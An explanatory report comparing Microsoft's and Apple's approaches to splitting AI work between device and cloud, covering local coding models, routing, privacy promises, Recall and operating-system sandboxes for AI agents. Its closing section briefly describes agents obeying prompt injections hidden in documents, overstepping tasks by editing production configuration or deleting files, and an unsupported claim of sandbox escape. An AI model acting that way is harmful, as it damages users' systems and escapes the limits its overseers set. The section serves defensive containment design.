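On a Windows PC with enough memory, the developer selects MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in Copilot and types a task. Copilot adds its own instructions and a list of available tools, such as searching files or running a command, and passes everything to the model on the same machine. Because the model cannot open files itself, it writes a request to search for the code that handles dates, for example. Copilot runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes a request for the two or three files that look relevant.

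After finding the faulty line, the model writes a replacement and Copilot changes the file. The model then writes the command that runs the tests. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* explains that if the developer has turned on Copilot's local sandbox, the command can by default change files in the project's working folder and in temporary folders, but not in most of the disk. If a test fails, Copilot gives the error message to the model, which tries again. When the tests pass, the developer still has to check the change, because it can pass them without fixing the real problem.

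All of this can happen on the PC, but Microsoft also wants to split the work between the PC and the cloud. In June it described a mode of Copilot CLI in which a cloud agent plans the job and hands the simpler parts to a local model. The request would then go to a cloud model even if the laptop fixed the date.

On a Mac, the developer has to make more choices first. One option is to download an open-weight coding model, run it with MLX and connect it to Xcode. Another is to use Copilot CLI, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. GitHub's *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models* (2026) explains how to use Copilot CLI offline and how to connect it to models running in Ollama, a popular program for local models that also works on Macs.

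From then on the steps are much the same. The agent searches the project and gives the model the relevant files, the model proposes an edit, and the agent runs the tests and returns any errors. If the developer picks Claude or Gemini in Xcode instead, the model runs in a data centre, and the files it needs are sent there.

The main difference is who puts the system together. Microsoft supplies a model and an agent that it has tuned to work together. On a Mac, the developer picks each separately, which takes more effort but makes it easier to switch when a better model appears.

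### Specialist models, general models and hosting

Microsoft led with a specialist coding model in October, and it is also developing one for spreadsheets. In *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), Microsoft describes starting from MAI-Code-1-Flash to build the spreadsheet model and reports that the resulting model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks.

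Apple developed all its AFM 3 models from a common base and built them into its operating systems, where people may never think about which model they are using. The Aion models are Microsoft's nearest equivalent.

| Model | Parameters (active at once) | Main purpose | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 138 billion (5 billion) | Coding in Copilot | Machines with over 120 GB of memory recommended |
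| Aion 1.0 Plan | 14 billion | Reasoning, using tools, managing files | "Capable" Windows PCs |
| Aion 1.0 Instruct | Not given | Summaries, rewriting, accessibility | Windows PCs; Edge |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion (1–4 billion) | Voices, dictation, images | Apple's most capable chips |
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion (all) | General text and images | Apple devices |

The companies differ most clearly over agents. Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, for complex reasoning and agents' tool use. Microsoft designed Aion 1.0 Plan to do similar work on the PC. If Plan works well, Windows PCs will be able to do locally what Apple has so far kept mainly on its servers. But Plan, with 14 billion parameters, may make too many mistakes in tasks with many steps, and Microsoft's June announcement included no test results for it.

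Both companies also support running other developers' models on their computers. Microsoft offers Foundry Local, a program for running them on Windows, and has promised to adapt some for RTX Spark. Microsoft's *AI for Windows developers* claims "the deepest local AI stack of any platform". Apple has MLX, and in September Apple used four linked Mac Studios to run a model far larger than either of its own on-device models.

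Microsoft and Apple compete most directly for developers in hosting models. A programmer who plans to run open-weight models can run many of them on either system, and so has little reason to care about Aion or AFM 3. Microsoft has even made its own coding model available to people who write software for Apple devices. GitHub's *MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces* (2026) lists Xcode among the programs where they could use the model's first version through the cloud.

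### How far local models trail the cloud

The gap is easiest to see with very small models. *Using Local AI to Cut Copilot Usage Based Billing Shock* (2026), in Visual Studio Magazine, tested several on fixing a tiny bug and summarizing a five-file project. Google's gemma3, with 4 billion parameters, answered in 13 seconds but got the bug wrong. Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion, fixed it in about two minutes but needed 13 minutes for the summary. Microsoft's phi4 fixed the bug in 17 seconds, and GPT-4.1, a cloud model, fixed it in under two seconds.

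This was one person's informal trial, but phi4 has 14 billion parameters, the same as Aion 1.0 Plan, so models of that size can evidently do small jobs at a reasonable speed. Handling a bug in a few lines of code is still much simpler than the work developers pay for agents to do.

Newer tests show clearer differences between larger models. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, compares open-weight models with small cloud models. On the FrontierCode 2.0 test, the cloud models Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 27.7 and 21.9, while the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 19.3 and 14.2. On an older version of the test, DeepSeek scored within three points of Haiku and slightly above Luna, so the gap depends heavily on how hard the tasks are.

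Many of these models would not fit on a Surface laptop. GLM 5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which at three bits each would take about 120 GB and leave almost no room for anything else. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, has 276 billion parameters and would barely fit, but it scored only 3.2.

Cognition did not include MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and Microsoft compared it only with small cloud models, so the gap between it and the best cloud models on the same tests is unknown. Microsoft's promise that RTX Spark PCs offer last year's frontier capabilities suggests a lag of about a year, but the published scores support only a weaker claim. One of the models that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash beat, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025, but it was Anthropic's small, cheap model rather than its best.

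Cloud models have also improved since October. Microsoft's *MAI Code 2 and Flash* advertises the smaller of its November models as 12 percent better than Haiku 5.5, and the larger as reaching 96 percent of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than Haiku.

Local models can improve without getting larger. Cognition built SWE-2 Flash by training Inkling-Small further on coding. SWE-2 Flash has the same number of parameters but scores 24.0 on FrontierCode 2.0, up from Inkling-Small's 3.2 and ahead of GPT-6 Luna. PC owners cannot download it because Cognition plans to share the weights only with industry partners and researchers, citing the risk of cyberattacks.

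## What stays on the device, what goes to the cloud, and what privacy is promised

Microsoft and Apple both decide whether to handle a request on the device or in a data centre mainly by how much computing it needs. The sensitivity of the request matters less than many users probably assume. The companies differ more in how they protect what they send. Microsoft relies on permission and written policy, while Apple designed servers whose software an iPhone or Mac checks before it sends anything.

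### How Windows chooses between the PC and the cloud

*Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence* sets a goal for agents to work on the PC when that makes sense and use the cloud when they need to, without giving a method for deciding between them. Microsoft has explained the method mostly for GitHub Copilot, where HydraFusion (since renamed Copilot Fusion) chooses the models.

A developer types a task and picks one of three effort levels, from Standard for everyday coding to Max for the most demanding work. GitHub explained in September that the software then weighs signals about reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use to find the most efficient way to get an acceptable result. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* calls the result of this process a full execution plan because it can involve several models. If the plan includes a reviewer, that model comes from a different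 family and can read the work but not change it. A file might therefore pass through two companies' models before the developer sees an answer.

GitHub's case for choosing models automatically rests partly on an AT&T engineer's account that developers would pick a powerful model for a hard task and then forget to switch back. GitHub also reported that Copilot Fusion at its Max setting scored 60 on the Coding Agent Index, a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was within two points of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5.5, at about half the cost per task.

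송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다*, a report for the Korean news site Wikitree, explained that Copilot's Auto setting considers the context of the task and the state of the KV cache, the model's running store of text, when choosing between the PC and the cloud. If a session moves from the cloud to the PC, the local model has to process all the text again. Microsoft measured its local coding model processing a 128,000-token prompt at about 770 tokens per second, so it would need nearly three minutes to process a session of that length before responding.

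The cache is therefore a good reason to leave a long session where it started. But if a developer begins in the cloud and an hour later asks the agent to look at a file of customer records, the same reasoning would favour sending that file to the cloud too.

Quality seems to be a smaller obstacle to staying local, at least for routine work. 송 cites Microsoft figures showing that the compressed coding model solved 70.8 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified and the cloud version 72.6 percent, a difference of nine problems in 500. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the compressed model scored higher, with 66.3 percent against 62.9, but that is a lead of only three tasks out of 89 and could easily be chance.

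Nikoletich and Schaefer say HydraFusion balances performance, cost and latency, but they do not list how sensitive the data is. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has shown that a router can take this into account. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI* that the company released a Mac feature called Hybrid Compute, which identifies private files and processes them locally, while cloud models handle advanced reasoning. This approach protects only the files that the software recognizes as private.

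### Who can override the choice

Developers can select a local model themselves instead of using Auto. An employer's administrators decide which models Copilot Fusion may use, and they can remove a model from Fusion while still letting people select it manually. They can also make Fusion the default for everyone.

Microsoft seems not to want developers to think about where their code is processed. Nikoletich and Schaefer write that Copilot coordinates local and cloud work "behind the scenes", which suggests that developers using Auto should not expect to be asked each time code leaves the PC. Most will probably welcome that, but those whose contracts require them to keep a client's code on site should select the local model explicitly.

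Even that does not put the computer offline, as 송 warns in a heading. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot CLI review* found that Copilot CLI sends usage data to GitHub by default, even when the user has not signed in, and that an offline mode stops this. Brethof AI is a small software vendor that tested the program on Linux, so this is modest evidence. The reviewers also connected Copilot to Ollama on their own machine, and Ollama then used a cloud model, so a developer who sees a local address in the settings can still be sending code to a data centre.

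Microsoft's sandbox for agents doesn't guarantee that data stays on the device either. GitHub (2026) describes model execution and tool isolation as separate concerns. A sandbox can stop a command from uploading a file to an unknown website, but for the agent to work on that file, Copilot has to pass its text to a model. If that model runs in the cloud, the text goes there even when the sandbox works as designed.

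### Gathering tax files with Copilot

Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, gave the example of Copilot gathering the files for a tax return without using the cloud. Herrera reported that doing this locally would be cheaper and faster.

The user first gives Copilot permission to use what is on the PC, which Millward lists as local context, files and recent activity. Copilot looks for likely documents, such as a salary statement in the downloads folder, a bank's annual summary and a scanned receipt for a donation. A local model can use their names and contents to identify which ones belong together. Copilot then collects them and drafts the email to the accountant. The documents leave the PC when the user sends the email, but by then the user has seen where they are going.

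Finding and sorting files meets Andreou's condition that local tasks should not need heavy computing. But if the user asks whether the rent on a spare room counts as a business expense, Copilot would have to read some of the same documents and reason about tax law, which is the kind of job a small model does badly and a cloud model does well. Copilot would then send the documents to the cloud because the question is harder, even though the documents are just as private.

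Microsoft promised that Copilot would use local context "with your permission". Permission to read a folder may not cover sending its contents to a server, and a user who has just seen Copilot do one tax job locally might reasonably assume that the next will be local too. It is also unclear whether the Copilot assistant will use HydraFusion or another method to choose where a request runs. Microsoft had not released these features when it described them, so it still had time to show users where each request goes.

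### Apple's three destinations

A request to Siri or another Apple Intelligence feature can be processed in one of three places. The device handles what its own models can manage, such as transcribing speech, reading text aloud and doing short text or image tasks. Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. Siri can also send some questions to a model run by another company.

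When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, it said the device first checks whether it can handle a request itself. If it can't, it sends the servers only the data relevant to that request. This is much the same test as Microsoft's, so a medical question that is too hard for the phone goes to the servers. Siri does not ask the user before using Private Cloud Compute. Apple's position is that it doesn't need to, because its servers should protect a request much as the device does.

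Suppose someone asks Siri when their sister's flight lands. The device can search its own index of messages and email for the flight number, and a small model may be enough to read out the answer. If they also ask Siri to compare the arrival time with a week of appointments, choose a restaurant on the way home and write to everyone involved, the request needs planning and several apps. It would probably go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro on Apple's servers, along with the relevant messages and appointments.

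Different privacy rules apply to outside models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Apple added to Siri in December 2024. By default, Siri asks before sending ChatGPT a question. Users can turn that off, but Siri still asks before sending a photo or file. Apple said that if users had not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI would not store their requests or see their IP addresses. For users who sign in, OpenAI's own terms apply.

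Apple gives users some ways to see or control where requests go, though most people will never find them. In Shortcuts, an app for building small automated routines, users can choose the on-device model, Private Cloud Compute or ChatGPT for a given step. They can also use the privacy settings to export a report of requests to Private Cloud Compute, but only after the device has sent them.

### Google's part, and where the servers are

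In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. Using a model that Apple developed with Google's help does not require sending users' questions to Google, as using Google's Gemini service does.

It is harder to establish whose data centres run the largest models. Apple originally built Private Cloud Compute from servers with its own chips, in data centres it controlled. In the January announcement, "cloud technology" could mean the systems Google used to train the models, the machines that answer requests, or both. Bloomberg reported the same month that Apple and Google were discussing whether to run a later, chatbot-style version of Siri on Google's servers.

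Whether a server can pass Apple's checks matters more for privacy than who owns the building. Apple could in principle require a machine in a Google data centre to pass the same checks. But Apple would have to trust Google's staff and suppliers with physical access to the hardware, and software checks protect less well against attacks that use that access.

### How a device checks Apple's servers

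An ordinary encrypted connection protects a request on its way to a data centre. The company running the server can then decrypt the request, and users have to trust that company to keep its promises. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to require much less of that trust. It described the design in June 2024 and published a fuller security guide and tools for researchers that October.

The protection begins when a server starts up. A security chip on the server holds secret keys that software cannot copy. As the server loads its software, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character in it. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint.

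Apple also records the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log, which is designed so that Apple cannot remove or rewrite an entry without being detected. Before an iPhone or Mac sends a request, it obtains attestations from several servers and checks that the fingerprints of their software appear in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

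Requests to Apple's servers travel through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. The device proves that it is entitled to use the service with a single-use token that does not identify its owner. Without these protections, an attacker who had taken over one server could try to steer a particular politician's or journalist's requests to it. Because requests are routed without identifying the user, the attacker would have to compromise a great many servers to have a good chance of intercepting a particular person's requests.

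The server deletes each request after answering it. It also encrypts its working storage with keys that it discards at each restart, so any data left behind by accident becomes unreadable. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server and inspect it, so its staff cannot look up what someone asked yesterday. Its engineers receive only a limited set of logs and measurements, which they have to define in advance.

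Outsiders can examine much of this. Apple promised to publish the software for each release within 90 days of entering it in the log. Researchers can run that software in a virtual version of the server on a Mac, and Apple has published the source code for some security-critical parts. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The devices require the servers to run this same software, so if researchers found code in it that secretly saved requests, the servers would be running that code too.

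These checks have limits. Researchers cannot open the machines in Apple's data centres and must trust Apple to have made the security chips and their keys honestly. Most of the server software is available only in compiled form, which is slower to study than source code. The fingerprint only identifies which software is running, so software with an undiscovered flaw would still pass the device's check. Even so, outsiders can check much more here than with most commercial AI services.

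### What Microsoft promises for its cloud

Microsoft makes its privacy promises for Copilot mostly in help pages, terms and contracts. Microsoft's *Use the Copilot on Windows app to get PC insights* covers a feature that answers questions about the user's computer. Copilot reads only the information it needs to answer, and only after the user agrees. Microsoft promises not to store personal files or system information, or use them to train models.

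Microsoft treats conversation activity separately, however, and says that Copilot may use it. Conversations can include content from files. If someone asks Copilot which of two bank statements shows the higher balance, a useful reply will contain a figure from one of them. That figure can remain in the conversation even if Microsoft keeps its promise about the file.

In GitHub Copilot, data retention depends on the model. GitHub (2026) announced in November that Claude Fable 5.2 requires data retention by default. GitHub left the model off for business and enterprise customers, so an administrator has to accept that condition before employees can use it. A company that allows the model should decide separately whether Copilot Fusion may use it, because otherwise developers may not notice when the retention requirement applies to them. Individual subscribers have no administrator to make the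 decision. Brethof AI adds that GitHub may train its models on prompts and code from people signed in to personal plans, unless they opt out.

Some customers want their data kept rather than deleted. Banks and law firms often have to keep records of what their employees do, including what they ask an AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office work, stores prompts and responses so that employers can search them during an audit or a lawsuit. Microsoft promises businesses that it won't train its foundation models on them. Apple's servers delete every request, so they could not provide such a record by themselves. The companies differ partly because Microsoft's customers want to keep records that outsiders can't see.

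Business customers can rely on contracts, auditors' reports and, ultimately, the courts. These are real protections, and breaking a privacy promise could cost Microsoft a great deal. But an independent researcher cannot examine the software that handles a Copilot request and confirm that a server is running it. Microsoft has the technology to offer something closer to Apple's system, because the "confidential computing" it sells in Azure also uses attestations to prove what a server is running. It does not appear to have built a comparable check into Copilot for ordinary users.

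The easiest promise to test is that a model runs locally. Anyone can disconnect the computer and see whether the model still works, as Microsoft did on stage when it ran its coding model in airplane mode. That shows the model can work without a server. A tester also has to watch the computer's network traffic to find out whether it sends anything when connected.

| Promise | Made by | What an outsider can check |
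|---|---|---|
| The selected model runs on the device | Microsoft, Apple | Disconnect the device; watch its network traffic |
| Private Cloud Compute deletes requests after answering | Apple | Study the published software, which devices require the servers to run |
| Staff cannot log in to a server and read requests | Apple | Study the same software; physical security rests on trust |
| Copilot does not store or train on files it reads for PC insights | Microsoft | Little directly |
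| Microsoft 365 Copilot does not train foundation models on business prompts | Microsoft | Contracts and audits, mainly for customers |
| ChatGPT does not store Siri requests from people who are not signed in | Apple, for OpenAI | Little directly |

### Recall, and why Microsoft asks so often

Microsoft learned in 2024 that keeping data on the device does not by itself reassure people. That May it announced Recall, a feature of the new Copilot+ PCs that took a screenshot every few seconds and let users search what they had seen. Recall stored and analysed the screenshots on the PC. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default during setup.

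Security researchers objected almost at once. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that the early version kept the text from the screenshots in a database that other software on the PC could read. A thief who got malware onto the computer would find passwords, bank balances and private messages already sorted and searchable. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a small program that extracted the data.

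In June 2024 Microsoft announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and then postponed the launch. It rebuilt the feature with stronger encryption and required users to prove their identity before searching. Recall reached ordinary Copilot+ PC owners in April 2025. The following month, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its windows. Signal's users had complained that Recall could capture their messages whatever settings they chose on their own PCs, because the person at the other end of a conversation might have it running.

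Microsoft has described Copilot carefully since then. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows semantic search and new homepage begin rolling out* (2025) said that Copilot listed recently opened files from the standard Windows "Recent" folder, without scanning the whole system or uploading anything automatically. It said that users gave permission for a file by attaching it to a message. Two months later, Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) said that finding files through a new search box would not give Copilot access to their contents.

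The same 2025 announcement included a preview of Copilot Actions for local files, which let Copilot sort photographs or extract information from a PDF. The October 2026 plans go further. Previously the user found a document and gave it to Copilot, but in the tax example Copilot searches for the documents itself and may have to open many files to find the right six. One permission then covers documents that the user has not thought about and may have forgotten.

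### What each assistant may read

Apple has the same problem, but with messages more than files. It promised in 2024 that Siri would draw on a user's messages, email, photos and calendar, and interpret what was on the screen. It delayed those features in 2025, and the new Siri was its second attempt to deliver them. Because Apple makes the operating system as well as the Messages, Mail and Calendar apps, Siri can reach that material without the user connecting any accounts. Copilot has to work with whatever mail and messaging services people use on Windows.

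| Material | Copilot on Windows | Siri and Apple Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Files the user attaches; under the October plans, files Copilot finds with permission | Photographs, notes and other content that apps make available |
| Recent activity | The list of recently opened files; wider use planned, with permission | Personal context from the device, such as calendar entries |
| Screen | What the user shares by starting a Copilot Vision session; Recall is separate and off by default | What is on screen when the user asks about it |
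| Email and messages | Email accounts the user connects | Messages and email on the device |
| Usual form of consent | Permission for a feature or file, with an option in some features to be asked every time | Turning on Apple Intelligence; a separate question before files go to ChatGPT |

Apple asks users for permission less often than Microsoft does. In early 2025 it began turning Apple Intelligence on automatically when people set up or updated a compatible device, which would have caused Microsoft far more trouble so soon after Recall. Apple could do this partly because it had a better reputation for privacy and could point to the design of its servers. That design protects data from Apple and from attackers in the data centre, but it doesn't address whether users, or the friends who wrote to them, wanted an assistant to read their old messages.

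Microsoft's frequent permission prompts also have a weakness. People who see many prompts tend to click through them, and "always allow" is convenient for anyone who uses a feature every day. Users can go back to being asked every time, or withdraw access altogether, in the PC insights settings, which gives a careful user more control than Apple does. But for someone who never opens the settings, a server that cannot keep the data is probably better protection.

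### Whether Apple had the idea first

Siegler called hybrid intelligence a smart thing to promote but "essentially what Apple has been touting" since its first attempt to rebuild Siri with AI. Siegler is right about the basic design, and Apple announced its version more than two years before Microsoft's event.

Microsoft had been talking about it even earlier, though, under a slightly different name. *Microsoft teased Windows vNext features during Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite event*, an undated and apparently unofficial copy of a Windows Central article, quotes Pavan Davuluri promoting "hybrid AI applications" that combine local computing with Azure. Qualcomm introduced the Snapdragon X Elite in October 2023, eight months before Apple Intelligence. The article also gives one of Microsoft's 2026 reasons for local AI, that it would reduce the company's server costs. The copy is a weak source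 for exact wording, but Davuluri described a similar approach in a later interview, The Rundown's *Microsoft's hybrid AI vision*, calling the Copilot+ PC a first step towards mixing local and cloud computing.

Microsoft did not take the general idea of splitting work between device and cloud from Apple, and Apple could have reached it without Microsoft. Phones and PCs were gaining chips that could run small models, but the best models were still far too large for them, so the split was the obvious response. Apple's more original contribution was Private Cloud Compute, and the main reason to resist Siegler's "essentially" is that Microsoft's October announcement did not copy it.

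Siegler also remarks that the workloads Apple could not run on the device "ended up being pretty much everything". This is surely exaggerated, since Apple's devices did handle notification summaries and other small jobs, and Siegler gives no figures. It is still a useful warning for Microsoft, because a company can advertise a division of labour between device and cloud and then find that its local models are too weak for most of what people ask. A developer with a 128 GB Surface can avoid relying on the cloud by choosing the local coding model and accepting its mistakes. The owner of an ordinary Copilot+ PC will have a much smaller local model, and is likely to depend more heavily on Microsoft's cloud and its privacy promises.

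## How Windows and macOS limit what an AI agent can do

Running a model locally keeps a developer's files out of a data centre but does not protect them from the agent, which can normally change or delete anything its user can.

An agent can misjudge how to do a job and change something it should have left alone. It can also obey a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page or document for agents to follow. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) describes how either problem could cause a coding agent to alter a server's configuration when it only needed to read it, or to delete unrelated files.

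Microsoft and Apple both use the operating system to limit the damage an AI agent can do. Microsoft wants a developer or IT department to set an agent's limits before the agent runs, while Apple relies more on users to decide which apps can access which files. But MXC, Microsoft's containment software, also runs on Macs, where it depends on a security mechanism that Apple built.

### Writing a policy for a coding agent

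Microsoft's 7 October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's files and use the tools that build and test them. It may also need to read the configuration of the production server, which delivers the site to the public, to find out how the site runs there, but it should not change that configuration. An agent with the user's full permissions might decide that editing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, and break the live site.

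With MXC, the developer or an IT administrator writes a policy in JSON, a text format for structured data. The policy lists the folders that the agent's programs can read, can change and cannot open. It also sets which internet destinations they can contact and whether they can use the screen and the clipboard, which people often use to copy passwords.

A policy for the website job might look like this:

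```json
{
  "command": "npm run build",
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\work\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\work\\server-config",
                      "C:\\Program Files\\nodejs"]
  },
  "network": { "egress": { "default": "deny" } },
  "timeoutMs": 600000
}
```

The field names follow the version 1.0 example in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), except for "readwritePaths", which Microsoft used in its June preview.

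Under this policy, the build command can change the website's files. It can read but not change the server configuration and Node.js, the software that runs the build. The policy blocks "egress", or outgoing network traffic, so the command has no internet access. MXC stops the command after 600,000 milliseconds, or ten minutes. If the build has to download a software package, it will fail until the developer allows connections to the server that hosts the package.

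### How Windows enforces the policy

The app that hosts the agent passes the policy and the command to MXC. Security researchers at Origin who read the June code found that MXC then picks a type of container and translates the policy into that container's restrictions. On Windows 11 the default is a process container, which builds on AppContainer, a technology Microsoft introduced in 2012 to confine apps from its store. The PC needs Windows 11 version 24H2 or later.

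MXC starts the command inside the container, and Windows blocks anything the policy does not allow. If the agent tries to save a change to the server configuration, the attempt fails. The agent can then try something else, such as adapting the website to the existing configuration, or ask the developer for help. It cannot give itself more access because it does not control the policy.

Developers can put a single command, a plug-in or the whole agent in a container. Confining the whole agent covers more, but an agent that uses a cloud model then needs permission to contact it. Copilot's local sandbox, which uses MXC, covers less. GitHub made the sandbox generally available on the same day as MXC. In June GitHub (2026) described it as restricting the shell commands that Copilot starts, but only if the developer has switched sandboxing on for the session.

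### Containers of different strengths

A process container starts quickly, but the programs in it share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the PC. For riskier work, MXC can use a separate Windows session, a Linux container or a microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Spcnet.it suggests process containers for low-risk jobs and microVMs for model-written code that has never run before.

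One kind of microVM takes about a tenth of a second to start and uses about 100 megabytes of memory, according to documentation cited in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a programmer's public notes on the software. Those demands would be low enough for frequent use on a modern PC. However, both of MXC's microVM systems were still experimental in October, so the containers best suited to the riskiest code were among the least finished.

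Linux containers on Windows are further along. A week before the event, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that companies could also use Intune, Microsoft's device-management tool, to disable them or to allow container images only from approved sources. MXC's use of these containers may not be as mature.

In June, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some policies its tools generated were too permissive. On Windows, MXC could not yet block a named folder or filter network traffic by destination. By October, the documentation described folder blocking as working on Windows.

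Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the release. According to the programmer's notes, none of the containers changed at the same time. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* therefore recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents, not a barrier to a determined attacker. This is one programmer's judgement, but Microsoft's release does not settle the matter either. CodeReport Global cautions against treating general availability as a security certification.

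Two days after the release, several programmers on the forum Hacker News doubted the quality of MXC's code. One counted about 350,000 lines of Rust, the programming language Microsoft used. Another replied that at least half of those lines were comments and tests. A third claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but gave no evidence when asked. None of this establishes a flaw, but so much new security code needs outside testing.

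### Telling an agent apart from its user

If an employee's agent renames hundreds of invoices overnight while working under the employee's account, the company's records may show only that the employee changed the files. The IT department then has to work out whether the employee, the agent or an intruder was responsible.

In October, Microsoft promised that it would "soon" use Entra, its service for signing employees in to company systems, to help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's. A company could then restrict an agent without stopping the employee from working.

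Many agents reach tools and data through MCP servers, small programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Windows already runs some of these, called contained MCP servers, in a separate session under a separate agent account. People can grant that account access to more resources when it needs them.

Coding agents are harder to move out of the user's session because they need the developer's own tools and settings. Microsoft describes a looser arrangement for them, in which the agent stays in the session and Windows can tag the processes it starts. The IT department can then see which actions came from the agent, and the developer may still have to confirm sensitive ones.

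Identity matters most on services outside the PC. CodeReport Global points out that MXC cannot control what a signed-in account may do on a remote service such as GitHub or Jira, a bug and task tracker. A policy can block Jira or let the agent connect to it. If the agent connects with the employee's account, it may be able to delete a project as well as read a bug report. Giving the agent its own account with fewer rights would solve that problem, but the company would have to set those rights in Jira, not MXC.

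### Managing agents across a company

Microsoft lets administrators set MXC policies centrally through Intune, so that a company with thousands of laptops does not need every developer to write a separate policy. At first this covers only process containers on Windows 11, and only agents that already work with MXC.

On 20 November, Nair (2026) described the Intune policies as something Microsoft was introducing, in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*. This suggests the feature was at least close to release six weeks after the event, but it doesn't show that every customer had it.

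Another Microsoft product, Agent 365, tracks the agents themselves. In May Microsoft announced that Agent 365 would find and manage agents running on Windows PCs, beginning with OpenClaw and later adding Copilot CLI and Claude Code. This would help IT departments because employees can install agents without telling them. In October Microsoft promised that administrators would also be able to use Agent 365 to manage MXC containers, apply policies and monitor what agents do. These plans go well beyond a sandbox for one developer, and Apple would find them the hardest part of Microsoft's approach to match quickly.

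### Which agents support MXC

Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* explains that MXC is a developer kit, not a consumer product. It therefore protects users only when an agent's maker builds it in or a developer runs the agent inside it.

The table combines the products that CRN, Spcnet.it and 新浪网's *Windows要好好管AI了！微软正式发布MXC* (2026) named in October.

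| Product | What it is | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Coding agent | Supported |
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | Supported |
| OpenClaw | Autonomous agent that people run on their own machines | Supported |
| Nvidia OpenShell | Software for confining agents | Supported |
| Replit | Programming environment with an agent | Supported |
| LM Studio | Program for running local models | Supported |
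| Unsloth AI | Tools for training and running models | Supported |
| Anthropic Claude Code | Coding agent | Promised |
| Box | File storage for businesses | Promised |
| Manus | General-purpose agent | Promised |
| Perplexity | AI search engine and assistant | Promised |

Reuters reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia would use MXC. On the day of the release, only OpenAI and Nvidia had a supported product, and CRN listed Anthropic's Claude Code as still to come. Nearly three weeks later, Spcnet.it still listed Claude Code as forthcoming.

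The entry for Codex is a little less certain than the table suggests. A commenter on Hacker News also wrote that Codex uses MXC on Windows, but the programmer could not confirm this from MXC's code or documentation. The news reports probably all drew on Microsoft's announcement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Nvidia had already developed OpenShell, which has its own rules for files, processes and networks. This probably made it more urgent for Microsoft to have containment ready when Nvidia-based PCs went on sale. One programmer who builds on OpenShell asked on Hacker News why every company makes its own sandbox instead of agreeing on a common way to write policies. Another answered that Microsoft had required MXC to work on several operating systems, which OpenShell does not do as fully.

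### What a Mac allows an agent to do

Apple requires apps in the Mac App Store to use the App Sandbox. *Sandboxing on macOS* explains that the sandbox strictly limits which parts of the disk an app can reach. A sandboxed app usually gains access to another file when the user chooses that file in an Open window. Apps from outside the store, including most coding agents, do not have to use the sandbox.

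macOS also protects certain things from apps that have no sandbox. An app needs the user's permission to open the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, to use the camera, to record the screen or to control other apps. These prompts work fairly well for an ordinary program with one purpose. A video-calling app obviously needs the camera, for example, and probably doesn't need someone's tax records.

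macOS permissions are less suited to a coding agent. Suppose the developer in Microsoft's example keeps the website and the server configuration in Documents on a Mac, and starts the agent from Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. macOS asks whether Terminal may open files in Documents. If the developer agrees, the agent can read and change everything there. The prompt has no option to let the agent change the website but limit it to reading the server configuration. If the developer keeps the files elsewhere in the home folder, macOS may not ask.

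Agent makers fill this gap with Seatbelt, an older part of macOS. *The Mac Sandbox*, a document from Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, distinguishes Seatbelt from the App Sandbox. A program can use Seatbelt to confine itself, or another program it starts, with a written list of rules. runok's *macOS Sandbox (Seatbelt)* explains that the Mac's kernel applies those rules to the program, and to any programs it starts, for as long as they run. A developer can therefore let an agent change one folder and only read another, much as on Windows.

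Apple has marked "sandbox-exec", the command that starts a program under Seatbelt, as deprecated since 2016, which normally means developers should stop relying on it. In a 2025 post, the programmer Simon Willison complained that everyone still used it because Apple offered no "easy, documented, supported way" to limit a program's files, memory and network access.

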